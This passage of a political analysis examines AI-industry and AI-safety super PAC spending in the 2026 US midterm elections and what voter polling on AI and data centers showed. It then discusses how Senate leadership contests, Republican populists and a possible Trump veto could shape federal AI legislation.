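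Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its priorities include keeping the states' power to regulate AI and protecting whistleblowers (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of it go to elections. Much of the contest was therefore between people connected with rival AI companies, and each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

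Groups that want more AI regulation outspent groups that want light regulation on federal races, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million through November 6, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). A tracker run by the writer Molly White shows a slightly higher combined total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Either total is about 2% of the $3.69 billion that *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026) counted in outside spending on congressional races.

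These totals leave out much of the money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. That figure includes gifts from both Anthropic and OpenAI's side. Some money also went to state races. For example, Leading the Future funded a committee backing Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

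Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

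Spending in safe seats makes a super PAC's win rate nearly meaningless. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors took as a model. Fairshake claimed to have won 92% of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The AI super PACs had a similar record. They won the races their candidates were bound to win, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

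Two smaller groups that Gage classes as "AI populists", Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had the best record. All 11 candidates they opposed lost. But 11 races is a small number, and according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), groups skeptical of AI spent about nine times as much attacking Republicans as attacking Democrats. Anyone who mainly opposed Republicans in close races in 2026 would probably have looked successful. Gage lists "MAGA populists" as a separate faction, which was not among the three that spent substantial amounts on the election. Steve Bannon's side of the alliance has an audience but apparently no comparable campaign fund.

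| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
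| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

In Florida, the network that favors light regulation backed the Democrat, and the network that favors safeguards backed the Republican. In Nebraska, Public First supported Ricketts, a sponsor of the GUARD Act, against the independent Dan Osborn.

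### A Democratic primary in Manhattan

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. When he ran for the House seat of the retiring Jerry Nadler, Leading the Future made him its main target. In an early advertisement, the group argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", WYSU (2026) reported. The district is safely Democratic, so the June primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

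Bores, whom Leading the Future had sought to defeat, finished second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Democrats were not choosing between regulation and no regulation. Public First had supported Bores and outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to show they could elect "a vocal AI regulation champion".

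The result has ordinary explanations. Lasher had worked for Nadler and had his own following in Manhattan. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, so a large part of the advertising came from people with other interests. The district is also one of the richest in the country, so it is a poor guide to what voters elsewhere think about AI.

The race may have mattered more to politicians and donors than to voters. A state legislator could conclude that writing an AI safety law can provoke an $8 million campaign against its author. Sledge suggests that the attention the race attracted also led the industry's super PACs to keep a lower profile in the fall.

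### A Republican senator in South Carolina

In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, the industry's largest expenditure on a competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran advertisements portraying her as a Trump puppet who cared more about promoting his data center than about lowering the cost of living. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%.

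The nickname combined complaints about data centers, high prices and loyalty to an unpopular president, any of which could have moved voters. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where they had not won one in decades, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). Rouhandeh reported that AI groups favoring light regulation had given no other candidate even a third as much help as Graham. Their money therefore cannot explain those results. A national swing toward the Democrats probably accounts for most of Graham's defeat as well. The AI money may have made it worse by giving Andrews something to attack, but the result alone cannot show that.

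The same problem weakens Newsweek's finding that incumbents who supported AI were the most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it published the story, 13 had booster scores. But most House Republicans may have booster scores, in which case most of the losers would too. To show that a booster record lost candidates votes, Newsweek would need to compare the losers with skeptical Republicans in similar districts.

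### The 56% figure

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and 76% opposed building a new data center in their community. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based the strong claim in its headline on the 56% figure, and called data centers "a top issue" for most voters in a line below it.

By contrast, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that only 1% of voters said AI had driven their vote, the lowest share for any option, its founder, Brent Buchanan, said at an event described by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The two polls can both be right, because a voter can call many things a major factor but can name only one main reason. In the exit poll, prices, corruption and the war with Iran were each cited by more voters than AI was, according to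 Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*.

The exit poll question also combines AI with data centers, so a farmer worried about groundwater and a programmer worried about superintelligence would both have called the issue a major factor. An electrician who wanted the construction work would have given the same answer, since a voter can call something a major factor without opposing it.

The number also isn't evidence that anyone changed their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, but the party that wins nationally will usually win most of any group that includes three-quarters of voters. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A poll publicized by the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats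 a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). That advantage may help them in future campaigns, but a party can lead on an issue that decides few votes.

The 56% figure does support the weaker claim that candidates could no longer treat AI as a subject for specialists. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers.

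The 41 local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think of data centers, because people could vote on them without considering Trump. The developers' only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have covered other kinds of development. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the same event that there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate, since some parts of the country want the investment.

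### Who would write the Senate's AI bills

Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats in January, and AI has become an issue in the contest to lead them. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on November 12 that he would challenge Chuck Schumer for majority leader. A week later, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both, asking for a "day-one plan". He wanted outside evaluation of AI models and clear rules for holding companies accountable, and he asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement.

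Hickenlooper also suggested a select committee on AI, a temporary Senate panel that would concentrate on one subject. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had called for a bipartisan one in September, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Van Hollen prefers a joint committee, with members from both the Senate and the House. His reply to Hickenlooper, described by Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, also proposed to:

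- move bipartisan bills on safety, affordability and national security through the Senate
- require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for harm
- prohibit self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control
- bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995

A new committee would be useful because AI cuts across the work of every existing one. A single bill on chatbots can involve the Commerce and Judiciary committees, and one on layoffs goes to the labor committee that Sanders expects to chair. Leaders of existing committees have been doubtful, and they have an interest in opposing a new one, since they would have to share a subject that voters and donors now care about. Select and joint committees also often hold hearings and write reports but cannot send bills to the floor. A new one could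 spend months finding members and staff, while the standing committees already have bills ready. Sanders would probably lose more than he gained if the new committee took AI and employment away from his own.

Schumer plans to work through the incoming committee chairs. A spokesperson told Giella that he had been preparing an AI agenda with them for months so that Democrats could "hit the ground running". His critics point to his last attempt, in 2023, when as majority leader he held nine closed forums on AI and invited technology executives. The resulting report emphasized new funding, and bills on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and privacy then failed. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had urged him to hold public hearings, think the secrecy contributed to the bills' failure. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Because the bills needed 60 votes in the Senate, losing Republican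 support was probably the greater obstacle, although public hearings might have made it more embarrassing for Republicans to leave.

Van Hollen also wants to change Senate procedure so that powerful companies cannot block bills indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). This could matter more than any committee, because if Democrats abolished the 60-vote rule, which a simple majority can do, they could pass AI bills through the Senate without Republican votes.

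Sanders, Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan support Van Hollen. In late November, 16 senators publicly backed Schumer and six backed Van Hollen. Three more opposed Schumer without naming an alternative, and about 31 had not taken a clear position.

### What happens to the right's influence

Josh Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship, which let him call grieving parents and AI researchers to testify on camera. From January 3, Democrats will choose the witnesses and be able to issue subpoenas, and Trump cannot veto their hearings. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects Democrats' plans to investigate AI companies, data centers and the White House's ties to the industry.

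Hawley's vote, however, may matter more than before. With 56 seats, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to pass a bill. The GUARD Act already has seven Republican sponsors, so Democrats could pass it without Hawley if the others held firm. Far fewer Republicans are willing to support compulsory testing or liability, and Hawley would be among the first Republicans they approached. He could ask for a lot in return, but he would still have to find three more Republicans to vote for the bill.

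Ted Cruz, who will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, has talked of bipartisan negotiations on AI. He has an incentive to negotiate seriously because Democrats can ignore him if they win over four other Republicans, and a negotiated bill is probably his best remaining chance of overriding state laws.

Bannon has nothing to offer Senate Democrats directly, but he could matter a great deal if he changed Trump's mind, because getting the president's signature is now the main obstacle to most AI bills. So far he has not persuaded him. The election may have strengthened Bannon's argument that the Republican Party should not side with technology companies, and eight days later Hawley called for a national halt to data centers. Other Republicans, including John Curtis of Utah and Tom Cotton of Arkansas, broke with Trump in late November over Jensen Huang's return as head of the chipmaker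 Nvidia. They were concerned about national security, so they will not necessarily join the populists on jobs or superintelligence.

### Trump's veto

Even with 56 Democrats in the Senate, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators. This is a more serious obstacle for some bills than for others.

| Kind of bill | Trump's record | Likely effect of the veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child safety | Signed the Take It Down Act; wanted to spare state child-safety laws | Small; he might well sign |
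| Reports on AI layoffs | Rejects new guardrails, though reports would restrict nothing | Could pass as part of a larger bill |
| Electricity costs | Says technology companies must pay; supported a weak bill | Pushes Congress toward a weaker bill |
| Testing, shutdown powers and liability | Rejected federal guardrails in September | Gives him leverage to demand preemption |
| Robot tax or a compulsory 50% public stake | Likes small, voluntary stakes | Probably fatal, even if the Senate passed it by simple majority |
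| National data center halt, development pause or superintelligence ban | Promotes data centers and calls the danger a hoax | Almost certainly fatal until January 2029 |

State AI laws also stay in force if neither party can enact its own federal bill. Democrats could block a Republican bill in either chamber if it overrode state laws without setting strong federal rules, and Trump could veto a Democratic bill that set a federal floor and left stricter state laws in place.

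Attaching AI rules to the annual defense bill would make a veto politically riskier for Trump, but he has vetoed a defense bill before. He did so in December 2020, partly because the bill did not repeal the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode the veto, with many Republicans voting against him.
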